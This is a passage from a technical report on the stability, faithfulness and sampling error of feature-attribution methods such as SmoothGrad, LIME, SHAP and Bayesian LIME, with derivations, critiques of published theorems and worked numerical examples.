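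These limits are loose, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, because they combine the steepest slope anywhere with the worst outcome for every feature. For a colour image with 150,528 features, 2√d is 776. Lin and colleagues also leave LIME out of their list of constants because its behaviour depends on the weighting, penalty and intercept that the user selects.

### Guarantees for most pairs of inputs

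A single steep region can make G large even if hardly any data lie near it. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, therefore replace the worst case with a probability. They consider pairs of inputs drawn from the data that are at most a distance r apart. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant G if, for at least a share 1 − α of these pairs, its outputs differ by no more than G times the distance between the inputs. They define the astuteness of an explainer as the share of these pairs whose attributions differ by no more than λ times that distance.

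With Euclidean distances, their theorems set λ to 2√d·G for SHAP and for methods that remove one feature at a time. For methods that remove one feature at a time, the stated astuteness is at least 1 − α. It can be lower for SHAP, which also runs the model on inputs with many missing features, where the model may be steeper. The result for RISE uses λ = √d·G and covers only the case α = 0, in which every pair satisfies the condition.

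The guarantee in the theorem about removing one feature holds only if the limit on the slope also covers the incomplete inputs that the method creates and runs the model on. Khan and colleagues write that the theorem needs no further assumption, but there is a counterexample. Suppose that x₁ is at least 1 throughout the data, and let f be sin(1000x₂) times a smooth factor that equals 1 at x₁ = 0 and vanishes from x₁ = 1 upwards. The output is zero for all real data, so the model satisfies the condition with α = 0 and any G, however small. Yet the score for the first feature is −sin(1000x₂), which changes at a rate of up to 1,000.

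The team compared predicted and measured astuteness for four types of classifier on seven datasets, with three explanation methods. They summarized each comparison by the area between the two curves over a range of λ. Measured astuteness was higher than predicted in every case, with areas from 0.003 to 0.761, so the prediction held but was sometimes very loose. They set r to the median distance between training points, which counts half of all pairs as close, so the result is only weak evidence about inputs that barely differ.

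Khan and colleagues also propose using astuteness to choose between methods. LIME had higher astuteness than SHAP on all four benchmark datasets when the model was a neural network, but SHAP had higher astuteness on three of the four when the model was a logistic regression. These comparisons depend on the units of the attribution scores. Halving every score that a method produces raises its astuteness at a given λ without making its ranking of the features more stable.

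Even when astuteness is high, the guarantee can leave out the cases that matter most to a reader. For example, if 1 per cent of close pairs lie on opposite sides of a steep decision boundary, a guarantee for 99 per cent of pairs may exclude all of them.

### Whether the prediction survives extra features

In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) use "stability" for a different property. They turn an attribution into a selection, for example the quarter of the image patches with the highest scores, and hide the other features. The selection is stable if the model's predicted class stays the same when they reveal more features. In one of their examples, a vision transformer recognises a goldfish from the selected patches but switches to an axolotl when they reveal one more patch.

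To obtain a guarantee, they replace the classifier with an average of its outputs over random masks, each of which keeps any given feature with probability q. Revealing one more feature affects only the share q of masks that keep it, and in each of those the probability of a class changes by at most 1. The averaged probability therefore changes by at most q per feature. The predicted class cannot change until the gap between the two leading classes has closed, so it is safe to add up to

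(gap between the two leading classes) / (2q)

features. With a gap of 0.6 and q = 1/8, this is 2.4, which means two features. Since the gap is never more than 1, the guarantee covers at least one feature only if q is ½ or less.

Gaussian noise is unsuitable for this purpose because adding it to a mask of zeros and ones turns some zeros into other numbers, which reveals part of what the mask should hide. Random masks have a further advantage, because the features need not be kept or dropped independently. Xue and colleagues construct a set of linked masks for which 64 runs of the model give the exact average, without sampling error.

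They tested the method on two image models and one language model, dividing each image into 64 patches. When they searched for patches whose addition to a selection would change the vision transformer's prediction, the prediction often stayed the same with up to half the image added, far more than the proof guarantees. Smaller values of q strengthened the guarantee but lowered accuracy, most of all for the ResNet-50 image model. The guarantee applies only to the averaged classifier, so a user who wants it must also use that classifier for predictions. It does not limit how much the scores change when the input changes, and a small change in the image could still lead to a different selection.

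## What stability costs in faithfulness

Averaging gradients over a neighbourhood usually moves the scores away from the gradient at the input. Whether this makes them less faithful depends on what the reader wants the scores to match.

### How large the bias can be

With unlimited samples, the bias of SmoothGrad and C-LIME at x is E[∇f(x + σz)] − ∇f(x). If the curvature of f never exceeds β, its length has a simple limit:

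1. The gradients at x + σz and x differ by at most β times the distance between the two points, which is βσ‖z‖.
2. The average of a set of vectors is never longer than their average length, so the bias is at most βσE‖z‖.
3. E‖z‖ is at most √d, the square root of the average of ‖z‖².

Therefore

bias ≤ βσ√d

The factor √d in the bound is necessary. For the function (β/2)(x₁|x₁| + … + x_d|x_d|), every partial derivative at the origin is zero but every SmoothGrad score is 0.798βσ, so the bias is 0.798βσ√d. The second derivatives of this function jump at zero, but rounding off the jumps changes the result very little.

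A better limit holds for small σ if the Hessian also changes slowly. Suppose it changes at a rate of at most ρ, so that the Hessians at two inputs differ by no more than ρ times the distance between them. The gradient at a noisy copy is then

∇f(x + σz) = ∇f(x) + σ∇²f(x)z + remainder

where the remainder is no longer than ρσ²‖z‖²/2. The middle term averages to zero because the noise is symmetric, and the average of ‖z‖² is d, so

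bias ≤ ρσ²d/2

For x³, ρ is 6 and the bias equals the limit of 3σ². With many features, the bias can still come close to the limit. For example, the function (ρ/2)[x₁(x₂² + … + x_d²) − x₁³/3] has a bias of ρσ²(d − 2)/2 at every input.

The limit from ρ is lower than the limit from β when σ√d, the typical distance of the samples from x, is below 2β/ρ. In the wave function 2x₁ + 0.1 cos(20x₂), only the second feature adds curvature, so d is effectively 1. With β = 40 and ρ = 800, the two limits cross at σ = 0.1, where both are 4 and the actual bias at A is 1.46. At σ = 0.01, the limit from β is 0.4, the limit from ρ is 0.04, and the actual bias is 0.033.

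A larger σ raises these limits on the bias and lowers the limit on instability, 0.798·G/σ. The product of the instability limit and the bias limit βσ√d is the same at every σ, so halving one doubles the other. The actual bias and instability of a particular function need not follow this trade-off between limits. On a quadratic, for example, smoothing adds neither bias nor stability. By the triangle inequality from the earlier section, bias is unavoidable only when the attribution changes less than the gradient does.

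Tan and Tian (2023) gave the first proof of a trade-off for SmoothGrad in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*. They argue that for any model, an explanation method may become less faithful as it becomes more robust, and support this with tests on six explanation methods and four network designs. They also prove that a robust model yields robust explanations without losing faithfulness, and that combining a non-robust model with a smoothing kernel yields strictly more robust explanations. "Strictly" is too strong if robustness is measured by the stability constant L, because smoothing 10x₁x₂ leaves L at 10 for every σ. And if "robust" means that a model's output changes slowly, a robust model can still have an unstable gradient, as with the nearly flat but strongly curved function 0.001 cos(200x₂).

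### Stability when the model is retrained

*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) also examines this trade-off, but it measures stability by how much the attribution for a fixed input changes when the training data change.

For faithfulness, they prove that the distance between SmoothGrad and the gradient is at most Λσ√d. This is the first bias limit again, because Λ is an upper limit on the curvature, which they compute from the norms of the network's weight matrices. The limit requires activation functions whose slopes change gradually. Just to the left of the kink in max(0, x), the gradient is 0 but SmoothGrad returns about ½, however small σ is. The limit therefore does not cover the ReLU networks in their experiments.

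On the stability side, they compare two training sets that differ in one example and limit the resulting change in the attribution. Their introduction describes an improvement by a factor of 1/σ, but the theorem gives

1/σ^(1/(1 + q))

where q is the product of a step-size constant and a limit on how fast the gradient of the training loss changes with the weights. The improvement is slower than 1/σ whenever q is above zero. If q = 1, halving the limit takes four times the noise. When σ is very small, the limit for SmoothGrad is actually higher than the one for the plain gradient.

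Ye and Farnia trained two networks on separate halves of the data and compared their maps for the same test images, because retraining a network for every changed example would have taken too much computation. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger σ consistently brought the two networks' maps closer together and moved each map further from its own unsmoothed version. Averaging can also shorten gradients, which reduces the distances between maps without improving agreement, so two other measures are more informative. SSIM is a standard index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Overlap is the number of pixels among the 500 highest-scoring in both maps, divided by the number among the 500 highest-scoring in at least one.

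The table gives the ImageNet results for gradient maps, with σ at 15 per cent of the pixel range and 100 samples per map.

| Difference between the two networks | SSIM, plain | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images (both ResNet50) | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training recipe (both ResNet50) | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Design (ResNet50 and Swin-T) | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
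| Design (Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T) | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

Smoothing raised the overlap in all 18 such comparisons, including those for other attribution methods, and raised SSIM in 15. Agreement was still poor, since an overlap of 0.122 means the two maps share only about 110 of their top 500 pixels.

None of this measures L. A linear model has L = 0 even if every retraining gives it different weights. A training procedure that always produced the model 10x₁x₂ would give perfectly reproducible attributions, but L would be 10. Ye and Farnia note that their notion of stability does not imply robustness to adversarial input changes.

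Smoothing can nevertheless help with both problems for the same reason. Suppose one training run produces the rippled bowl from an earlier section, x²/2 + 0.01 sin(100x), and another produces the same bowl with the ripple reversed. At x = 0 their gradients are 1 and −1. Smoothing with σ = 0.03 gives scores of 0.011 and −0.011, because it removes the detail on which the two runs disagree. Someone studying the data may want that detail removed, but someone debugging one of the models may need it. Ye and Farnia similarly recommend fidelity for debugging and stability for discovering patterns in the data.

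### Two targets for a faithful attribution

Yeh and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the right amount of smoothing can improve both stability and faithfulness. They measured faithfulness by infidelity, the average squared difference between the output change predicted from the scores and the actual change.

For Gaussian steps of scale s, infidelity has a simple form. The scores that minimise it are the least-squares slopes of f around x, which by the equivalence theorem are the SmoothGrad scores at σ = s. Any other attribution a(x) does worse by an exact amount:

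infidelity of a(x) = lowest possible infidelity + s²‖a(x) − ∇f_s(x)‖²

Attribution scores are more faithful at the point x the closer they are to ∇f(x), and more faithful over the neighbourhood the closer they are to ∇f_s(x). The difference between these two gradients is the smoothing bias. Raising σ from 0 to s moves the scores from ∇f(x) to ∇f_s(x), which makes them less faithful at the point but more faithful over the neighbourhood.

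The table shows this for the wave function at A = (1, 0.05). Its last two columns give the square root of the infidelity for two step sizes.

| σ | Second score | L | Distance from gradient | Typical miss, s = 0.02 | Typical miss, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.68 | 40 | 0 | 0.0077 | 0.167 |
| 0.02 | −1.55 | 36.9 | 0.13 | 0.0073 | 0.156 |
| 0.05 | −1.02 | 24.3 | 0.66 | 0.0129 | 0.114 |
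| 0.1 | −0.23 | 5.4 | 1.46 | 0.0275 | 0.081 |
| 0.2 | −0.001 | 0.01 | 1.68 | 0.0319 | 0.084 |

Raising σ from 0 to 0.1 improves both stability and faithfulness for steps of 0.1, but it more than triples the typical error for steps of 0.02.

Stability and neighbourhood faithfulness do not always improve together. The least-infidelity score for exp(x) with steps of scale 1 is 65 per cent larger than the gradient and changes 65 per cent faster with the input. The plain gradient is therefore more stable here but less faithful over the neighbourhood.

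Yeh and colleagues state their result for any explanation and any smoothing kernel. They measure sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation within a fixed radius of x, and prove that smoothing brings it to at most the average sensitivity of the original explanation around x. That average can be higher than the sensitivity at x itself. For infidelity, they prove that the smoothed explanation's value is at most

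C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the original explanation around x. C₂ is never more than 1, and it is small when the errors of neighbouring explanations have opposite signs and cancel. C₁ is small when the model's own output changes vary little across the neighbourhood compared with those errors.

The theorem's stated condition, C₁ ≤ 1/√2, is too weak because the bound's denominator is positive only if C₁ is below ¼. Applying the triangle inequality repairs the theorem by changing the denominator to (1 − √C₁)², which is positive for every C₁ below 1 and makes the bound tighter.

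In their experiments, SmoothGrad lowered sensitivity and infidelity or left them level for three base methods on three image collections. For plain gradients on MNIST's handwritten digits, sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, where they multiplied the gradients by the input and measured infidelity by removing square patches, sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59 but infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24. The explanation they optimised for patch removal had by far the lowest infidelity on ImageNet, 0.04, but also the highest sensitivity, 1.33. These tests used large changes to the image, so they give no evidence about faithfulness at the point being explained.

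The team also tested whether lower infidelity helps people tell what a model relies on. They trained one classifier to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on the caption beside it, then asked 16 people which half of the image each model used. SmoothGrad had lower infidelity than gradients (0.38 against 0.55), but people were right 50 per cent of the time with SmoothGrad and 47 per cent with gradients, a difference of one answer out of 32. Removing exactly those two halves matches the infidelity measure to the question. An explanation optimised for that measure had an infidelity of zero, and people were right 88 per cent of the time with it.

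### No explanation is best everywhere

Han and colleagues prove a general theorem about neighbourhoods. Let 𝒢 be the set of simple models allowed as explanations, such as all linear functions. For each member of 𝒢, find its largest error over the whole input space, and let D be the smallest of these worst errors. However well an explanation fits f on one neighbourhood of x, there is another neighbourhood on which its largest error is at least D. The proof is short:

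1. Find the input x* where the explanation has its largest error. By the definition of D, this error is at least D.
2. Define a new neighbourhood by sampling uniformly along the straight line from x to x*.
3. This neighbourhood includes x*, so the largest error on it is at least D.

For the wave function, with error measured as the gap in output, D is 0.1, because every linear function is off by at least 0.1 somewhere along an endless wave of height 0.1. The tangent at A is exact there but is off by 1.57 at (1, 1.05). The linear function 2x₁ is never off by more than 0.1, but it is off by 0.054 at A.

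The theorem assumes nothing about the form of f, which limits what it proves. The new neighbourhood may extend arbitrarily far from x, so the theorem does not rule out an excellent explanation on a neighbourhood the user chose. If f is linear and 𝒢 contains all linear functions, D is zero and there is no conflict.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines the same difficulty in evaluation. It calls two measures rank-non-equivalent if they can rank explanations of the same output in opposite orders, and proves this for infidelity and two measures based on deleting words. Changing the step size alone can cause such a reversal. At A, infidelity ranks the gradient above SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 for steps of 0.02, but below it for steps of 0.1. The paper concludes that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, and that evaluators must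 justify their choice of comparisons by the explanation's intended use.

### Advice on how to change the output

One common use is deciding which way to move the features. Here the curvature sets the range within which the gradient is reliable. A step of length t in the direction of the gradient raises the output by at least

t‖∇f(x)‖ − βt²/2

which is positive for any t below 2‖∇f(x)‖/β. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* uses this bound to prove that gradients are informative when the curvature is limited. If f may be any polynomial, they are not, since some polynomial has the given value and gradient at x and any chosen labels at any finite number of other inputs. At A, the bound guarantees that lowering the second feature alone by less than 0.084 raises the output. The gain in fact lasts until the step reaches 0.1.

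A smoothed attribution is guaranteed to point in a direction that increases the output only if its magnitude is larger than that of its bias. On the rippled bowl at x = 0.031, the score at σ = 0.03 is 0.020 and the bias is 0.99. A user following the positive score would raise x, but if they can change x by at most 0.02, they can increase the output only by lowering x.

Even without such errors, a continuous score that changes sign must pass through zero, where it gives no advice even if the user could succeed by moving in either direction, as in the earlier example of the applicants. The impossibility theorem in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* rests on this conflict between continuity and useful advice. The paper uses the example f(x) = x², where a user wants to raise the output by at least τ and can move x by at most δ, with δ² larger than τ. Moving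 left is enough for every x up to (δ² − τ)/(2δ), and moving right is enough for every x from −(δ² − τ)/(2δ) upwards. With δ = 1 and τ = 0.5, these limits are 0.25 and −0.25, so a useful continuous score must be negative below −0.25, positive above 0.25 and zero somewhere in between. SmoothGrad's score is 2x at every σ, which is zero at x = 0.

The general theorem proves that counterexamples exist by placing a function with the same pattern along a line through the input space. It does not rule out success on a particular model. When the goal is to reach a favourable class, the step to the nearest point of the favourable region is both continuous and useful if the user can change every feature and the region is convex, as it is for linear classifiers.

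SmoothGrad on x² fails at only one input, but the paper warns against dismissing such points as rare. A method that always gives usable advice must be discontinuous somewhere, and everyone near the discontinuity has close neighbours who receive the opposite advice. The paper favours useful advice over continuity and suggests returning a set of directions instead of a single one.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved the other well-known impossibility theorem in this area. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but it is narrower than that. It covers only methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the difference from a baseline output and give each feature of an additive model the score it would get alone. For such methods and sufficiently flexible models, any test based on a feature's score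 satisfies

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate

in the worst case over models, which is no better than guessing. The proof builds models that behave in opposite ways near x but receive the same score, by adjusting them between x and the baseline. As noted earlier, the theorem does not apply to the gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME.

Bilodeau and colleagues state that the gradient can perfectly detect whether a model's output is sensitive to a feature over a small enough distance. Their proposition is false as written because it fixes one distance for a whole class of models that are required only to have a gradient at x. The functions 0 and Mx² have the same gradient at x = 0, but for any fixed distance, a large enough M makes the second one sensitive. The statement becomes true if the curvature is at most β. The gradient is then sufficient to distinguish changes above εr from changes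 below εr/2 within a distance r, as long as r is at most ε/(2β).

SmoothGrad has the same limitation. It gives the functions x and x − 10x² a score of 1 at x = 0 for every σ, but raising x by 0.2 from there increases the first function and decreases the second. Local scores can therefore be unreliable at larger distances on a curved function even when the theorem does not apply to the method.

The team's experiments are consistent with this. The team tested whether attributions could show which would increase the output more, raising or lowering a feature within 10 per cent of its range, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did far better than guessing on five small tabular datasets, but were close to guessing on three image collections. The theorem does not cover these methods, so it cannot explain that failure. The team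 suspects that the tabular models were simple enough for slopes to be a good guide. They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. They estimate that about 20,000 queries would usually detect whether a 1-Lipschitz model depends on any of ten features.

### Choosing the balance directly

Since σ controls faithfulness and stability only indirectly, Tadesse and colleagues propose choosing the scores by minimising a weighted sum of the faithfulness loss and the robustness loss described earlier. The user sets the weights.

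If the inputs are known in advance, this is a quadratic problem with a single solution. For new inputs, the team treats gradients as noisy measurements of an unknown explanation function and estimates that function by Gaussian process regression, which assumes that similar inputs have similar values. On a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, the estimate's total loss approached that of the joint solution as more gradients from other images were used.

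On most of the synthetic functions from the earlier tests, only the optimised scores covered the whole range of trade-offs. Part of the optimiser's advantage comes from the evaluation, which used the same losses that the optimiser minimises.

The choice of losses therefore matters as much as the weights. In the main experiments, the robustness loss counted all pairs of inputs equally. Setting the derivatives to zero then gives the solution exactly:

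score at x = (1 − c) × gradient at x + c × average gradient over all inputs

where c grows from 0 to 1 with the weight on robustness. This moves every score the same fraction of the way towards the average and involves no local smoothing. On the rippled bowl between −5 and 5, reducing L from 101 to 2.1 this way takes c = 0.98 and causes errors of up to 5.9, because it flattens the bowl along with the ripple. SmoothGrad reaches the same L at σ = 0.03 with errors of at most 0.99. On the cubic function the comparison is reversed, since moving towards the average reduces the differences between scores and SmoothGrad only adds bias.

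For the ImageNet experiments, the team used weights that depend on the distance between inputs. This makes the method more local, but the user must choose a length scale, much like σ. They also report that solving the quadratic problem can be slow. In discussing the balance between faithfulness and robustness, they cite user studies in which people were better at checking models for compliance with faithful explanations and better at answering what-if questions with robust ones.

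## Random error from a finite number of samples

The upper limits on instability assume unlimited samples. In practice an analyst draws a few dozen to a few thousand, so a second run at the same input gives different scores. The variance calculations and worked examples below are original to this report.

### How curvature produces random error

The model is deterministic, so the randomness comes only from the sampled points. If f is linear, its gradient is the same at every point, so SmoothGrad is exact with one sample. In this case, C-LIME is exact with d + 1 samples, which are enough to determine d slopes and an intercept.

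If f is curved, the scores depend on where the samples happen to fall. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) illustrates this for ordinary regression. Two random sets of points on the same curve give different fitted lines, even though the outputs contain no noise. If the points lie on a straight line instead, both sets give the same fitted line.

For a quadratic, f(x) = ½xᵀHx + b·x, one can calculate the size of this error. Let ‖H‖² be the sum of the squared entries of H, and let the total variance be the sum of the variances of the d scores. For SmoothGrad:

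1. The gradient at the noisy copy x + σz is ∇f(x) + σHz.
2. The random part, σHz, has an average squared length of σ²‖H‖².
3. Averaging n independent gradients divides this by n.

total variance of SmoothGrad = σ²‖H‖²/n

C-LIME receives outputs instead of gradients:

1. The output at x + σz is f(x) + σ∇f(x)·z + ½σ²zᵀHz. The best linear fit has the slopes ∇f(x), and its intercept absorbs the average of the last term. This leaves the residual r = ½σ²(zᵀHz − tr H), where tr H is the sum of the diagonal entries of H.
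2. When n is large, the error in the fitted slopes is close to the average of rz/σ over the samples.
3. The total variance is therefore about E[r²‖z‖²]/(nσ²).
4. The moments of a Gaussian give E[(zᵀHz − tr H)²‖z‖²] = (2d + 8)‖H‖².

total variance of C-LIME ≈ σ²‖H‖²(d/2 + 2)/n

With 20 features, C-LIME therefore needs about 12 times as many samples as SmoothGrad for the same accuracy. The ratio grows with d because each gradient contains d numbers and each output contains only one. The curvature of all the features affects that single number, and the regression wrongly attributes some of it to each coefficient. A feature's error in SmoothGrad depends only on its own row of the Hessian, whereas in C-LIME the attribution of even a feature with no curvature has a variance of σ²‖H‖²/(2n).

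For the wave function 2x₁ + 0.1 cos(20x₂) at A, with σ = 0.1 and 50 samples, SmoothGrad gives the first feature a score of exactly 2 in every run, but C-LIME's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

For non-quadratic functions, replacing ‖H‖² with its average over the sampled region turns the SmoothGrad formula into an upper bound. This follows from the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function by σ² times its average squared slope. The total variance also never exceeds G²/n.

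C-LIME's disadvantage can disappear when the noise is wide enough to span whole waves. At A, its second score varies by about 0.13, compared with 0.20 for SmoothGrad. On a shallow, rapid wave, the outputs that C-LIME uses stay within a narrow range, while the slopes that SmoothGrad averages vary widely. If the wave runs along one feature with frequency k, C-LIME has the smaller total variance once σ exceeds about √d/k.

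### The published sample-size bounds

Agarwal and colleagues derived the number of samples that guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For SmoothGrad it is

n ≥ C (G/ε)² ln(d/δ)

where C is an unspecified constant. Their proof requires the error in each feature to be below ε/√d, which would take d times as many samples as the formula states. The formula is nevertheless correct for any realistic δ. McDiarmid's inequality, applied to the length of the whole error vector, shows that

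n ≥ (G/ε)² (1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))²

is enough in any number of dimensions. For δ = 0.05 this is 11.9(G/ε)². In the wave function, G is 2 once the linear part is removed, so an error of at most 0.1 requires about 4,800 samples according to the bound. At A, about 750 are enough when σ = 0.1 and about 18 when σ = 0.01. The bound misses this difference because σ does not appear in it.

For C-LIME, with outputs between −1 and 1, the published bound is

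n ≥ C d ln(d/δ) / min(εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)²

When σ is small, the second entry in the minimum is usually the smallest, so the required n grows as 1/σ⁶. Reducing σ² from 1 to 0.01 would then multiply the required n by a million. But on a quadratic, the same reduction makes the variance a hundred times smaller.

The tests on the bankruptcy data, with σ² = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, matched the variance formulas rather than the bound. When σ was small, both methods needed fewer samples to become stable and to agree with each other. The gradient varies less over a narrower region, and a straight line fits better there. Agarwal and colleagues also attributed the result to the size of the neighbourhood, and suspected that their worst-case analysis had led to the opposite prediction.

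SmoothGrad also converged faster than C-LIME in their tests. The datasets had 2, 11 and 15 features, for which the quadratic formulas give ratios of 3, 7.5 and 9.5. The networks were not quadratic and the noise was wide, so these ratios explain why SmoothGrad was faster better than they explain how much faster it was.

The C-LIME bound is pessimistic for two reasons. It allows any function with outputs in the given range, including discontinuous ones. Its proof also uses the formula for regression without an intercept, which is why the bound depends on ‖x‖. With an intercept, moving the origin of the input space changes ‖x‖ but not C-LIME's slopes.

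The intercept matters a great deal at small σ. Averaging f(x + σz)z/σ would estimate the same scores without a regression, but *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019) notes that the variance of this estimate grows without bound as σ goes to zero. At A, with σ = 0.1 and 50 samples, the first score would vary by about 2.9 around its true value of 2. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that every part of the function adds to the variance of such estimates, even a part that does not affect the gradient. Least squares removes the constant and linear parts first, so only the curvature adds to the variance.

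### When a small sampling scale does hurt

A small σ increases the error if the output changes by an amount that does not shrink with the step. Suppose that each output contains an independent random error with standard deviation s. A regression divides differences in output by differences in input of size σ, which adds a variance of

s²/(nσ²)

to every coefficient. On a noisy quadratic, the total variance of C-LIME is then about

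[σ²‖H‖²(d/2 + 2) + d s²/σ²] / n

The random error is lowest at an intermediate σ. With two features, a single curvature of 40 and output noise of 0.001, the best σ is about 0.0045.

Jumps have a similar effect when samples cross them. If f steps up by s exactly at x, C-LIME's score for that feature is 0.4s/σ and varies by 0.30s/(σ√n). Every other feature has a true score of zero, but its estimated score varies by the same amount. For a step of height 1 and 100 samples, this variation is 0.3 at σ = 0.1 and 3 at σ = 0.01. If the nearest jump is several σ away, samples rarely cross it and it adds almost nothing.

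At a kink, the slope jumps but the output does not, so the variance caused by the kink does not depend on σ. At the kink of max(0, x), each gradient that SmoothGrad samples is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The variance of the average over n samples is 1/(4n) at every σ, and C-LIME's variance is about 0.27/n. Narrower sampling therefore reduces random error in a ReLU network only if it keeps the samples away from the kinks.

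### Choosing the number of samples by testing

LIME usually reports only a few features, and a small random error can change which ones it selects. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, let the data decide how many samples this selection needs. LIME often adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most strongly correlated with the part of the output that the fit does not yet explain. S-LIME adds a test to every step:

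1. Find the two candidates with the highest correlations, ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, and estimate the variance v of the difference between their contributions from one sample.
2. Accept the leader if ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ exceeds Z√(2v/n), where Z is the standard Gaussian threshold for the chosen confidence level. The factor of 2 is there because the order must hold in a second, independent run, which has its own error.
3. Otherwise, multiply n by (Z/Z′)², where Z′ is the observed gap divided by √(2v/n), and start again.

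At 95 per cent confidence, Z is 1.645. If 1,000 samples give Z′ = 0.5, the next attempt uses about 10,800 samples. An upper limit on n stops the search when two features are equally important, since no number of samples could separate them.

Zhou and colleagues ran LIME and S-LIME 20 times per input and compared the selected sets by their Jaccard index, the number of features the sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They tested a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 600 features. For one patient, LIME with 1,000 samples scored 0.37 for the first feature and 0.26 for the first five, while S-LIME, with up to 100,000 samples, scored 1.0 in both cases. For a second patient, LIME scored 0.18 for the first five and S-LIME scored 0.78.

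They also tested a smooth function with known slopes,

10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.05)² + 5.2x₄ + 5x₅

at an input where x₁ and x₂ have nearly equal slopes, as do x₄ and x₅. LIME's index fell to 0.82 and 0.79 at the steps where it had to choose within these pairs, while S-LIME's stayed at 1.0.

The confidence level applies to a single comparison. S-LIME tests only the two leading candidates at each step and repeats the tests as n grows, so the chance of an error somewhere in the list can be higher. The test also checks only whether another run would choose the same features, so it cannot detect that the sampled region is too wide for a linear fit.

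### Reporting the uncertainty

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) attaches an interval to each score. Its method, Bayesian LIME, treats the gap between the model's output and the linear fit as Gaussian noise, and allows more noise for perturbed copies far from x. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution for each score. The centre of this distribution is the ordinary LIME score, and its width indicates how much the score might change with more samples.

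A small first batch of samples also predicts how many are needed in total. For 95 per cent intervals the formula is

n ≈ 4s² / (m(W/1.96)²)

where s² is the mean squared error of the fit and m the average distance weight. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in the formula it is the distance from the score to either end, so an interval of full width W takes four times as many samples. The 4 appears because LIME switches features on and off at random, which gives each a variance of ¼. With Gaussian noise it would be 1/σ², as in the formula for noisy outputs. For 100 images of the digit 4, the required number ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter settings, so no single default suits every input.

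The team checked how often 95 per cent intervals from 100 samples contained the scores from 10,000 samples. The intervals did so between 91.4 and 97.2 per cent of the time on two tabular datasets and two image collections.

The intervals can be much too narrow for continuous features. On a curve, the gap between output and fit is largest at the samples farthest from x, which also influence the slope most, so the gap is not independent noise as the noise model assumes. For f(x) = x² with Gaussian samples, the true variance of the slope is 10σ²/n, but the noise model gives 2σ²/n, and a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the limiting slope only about 62 per cent of the time. The problem shrinks as the curvature spreads over more features. It largely disappears for features that are on or off with equal probability, because all samples are equally far from the centre along each feature. This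 may be why the intervals did well in the team's own tests.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (2023) tested Bayesian LIME on a wavy function with known importances. Coverage stayed at or below 80 per cent unless the intervals were impractically wide, even when the method could fit polynomials instead of straight lines. Smoothing bias may have contributed, because the intervals do not account for it. With Gaussian samples at A and σ = 0.1, the intervals would narrow around −0.23 as n grows, even though the slope is −1.68. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Bayesian LIME, may fail to capture a highly non-linear function.

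### Using the same noise at both inputs

To measure how much an attribution changes between x and x′, an analyst can draw the noise vectors z once and add them to both inputs. On a quadratic, this removes the random error because the gradients at x + σz and x′ + σz differ by H(x′ − x) for every z. A single sample therefore gives the exact change. C-LIME needs d + 1 samples to do the same.

On other functions some error remains, but it shrinks as the inputs get closer. If the curvature is at most β, each pair of SmoothGrad gradients differs by at most β‖x′ − x‖, so the standard deviation of the measured change is at most β‖x′ − x‖/√n. With separate noise, the error does not shrink with distance, so dividing by a small distance to estimate the stability constant L can produce a very large ratio from random error alone.

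The table shows the second SmoothGrad score of the wave function as the input moves from A towards B, with σ = 0.1 and 50 samples.

| Distance moved | Change with unlimited samples | Random error, separate noise | Random error, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0030 | 0.28 | 0.0040 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.28 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

At a distance of 0.01, sharing the noise reduces the error about as much as taking 50 times as many samples. At 0.1, about a third of a wavelength, it makes the error slightly larger, because when a copy of A is on a rising part of the wave, the matching copy of B is often on a falling part. Even at the short distances, the remaining error is larger than the change itself, so the comparison needs more than 50 samples.

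Shared noise improves the comparison between two scores, but both scores can still be wrong by the same amount. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't make it more accurate.

Random error may have affected a stability test by Slack and colleagues. Using estimated local stability constants, they reported that their Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP were on average 53 per cent more stable than the originals with equal numbers of samples. Since the Bayesian scores are centred on the same values as the ordinary ones, the gain probably came from the sampling. Their method samples more often from perturbations whose outputs the current fit predicts with least certainty. In a separate test, it converged within a few hundred queries, while random sampling took over 1,000.

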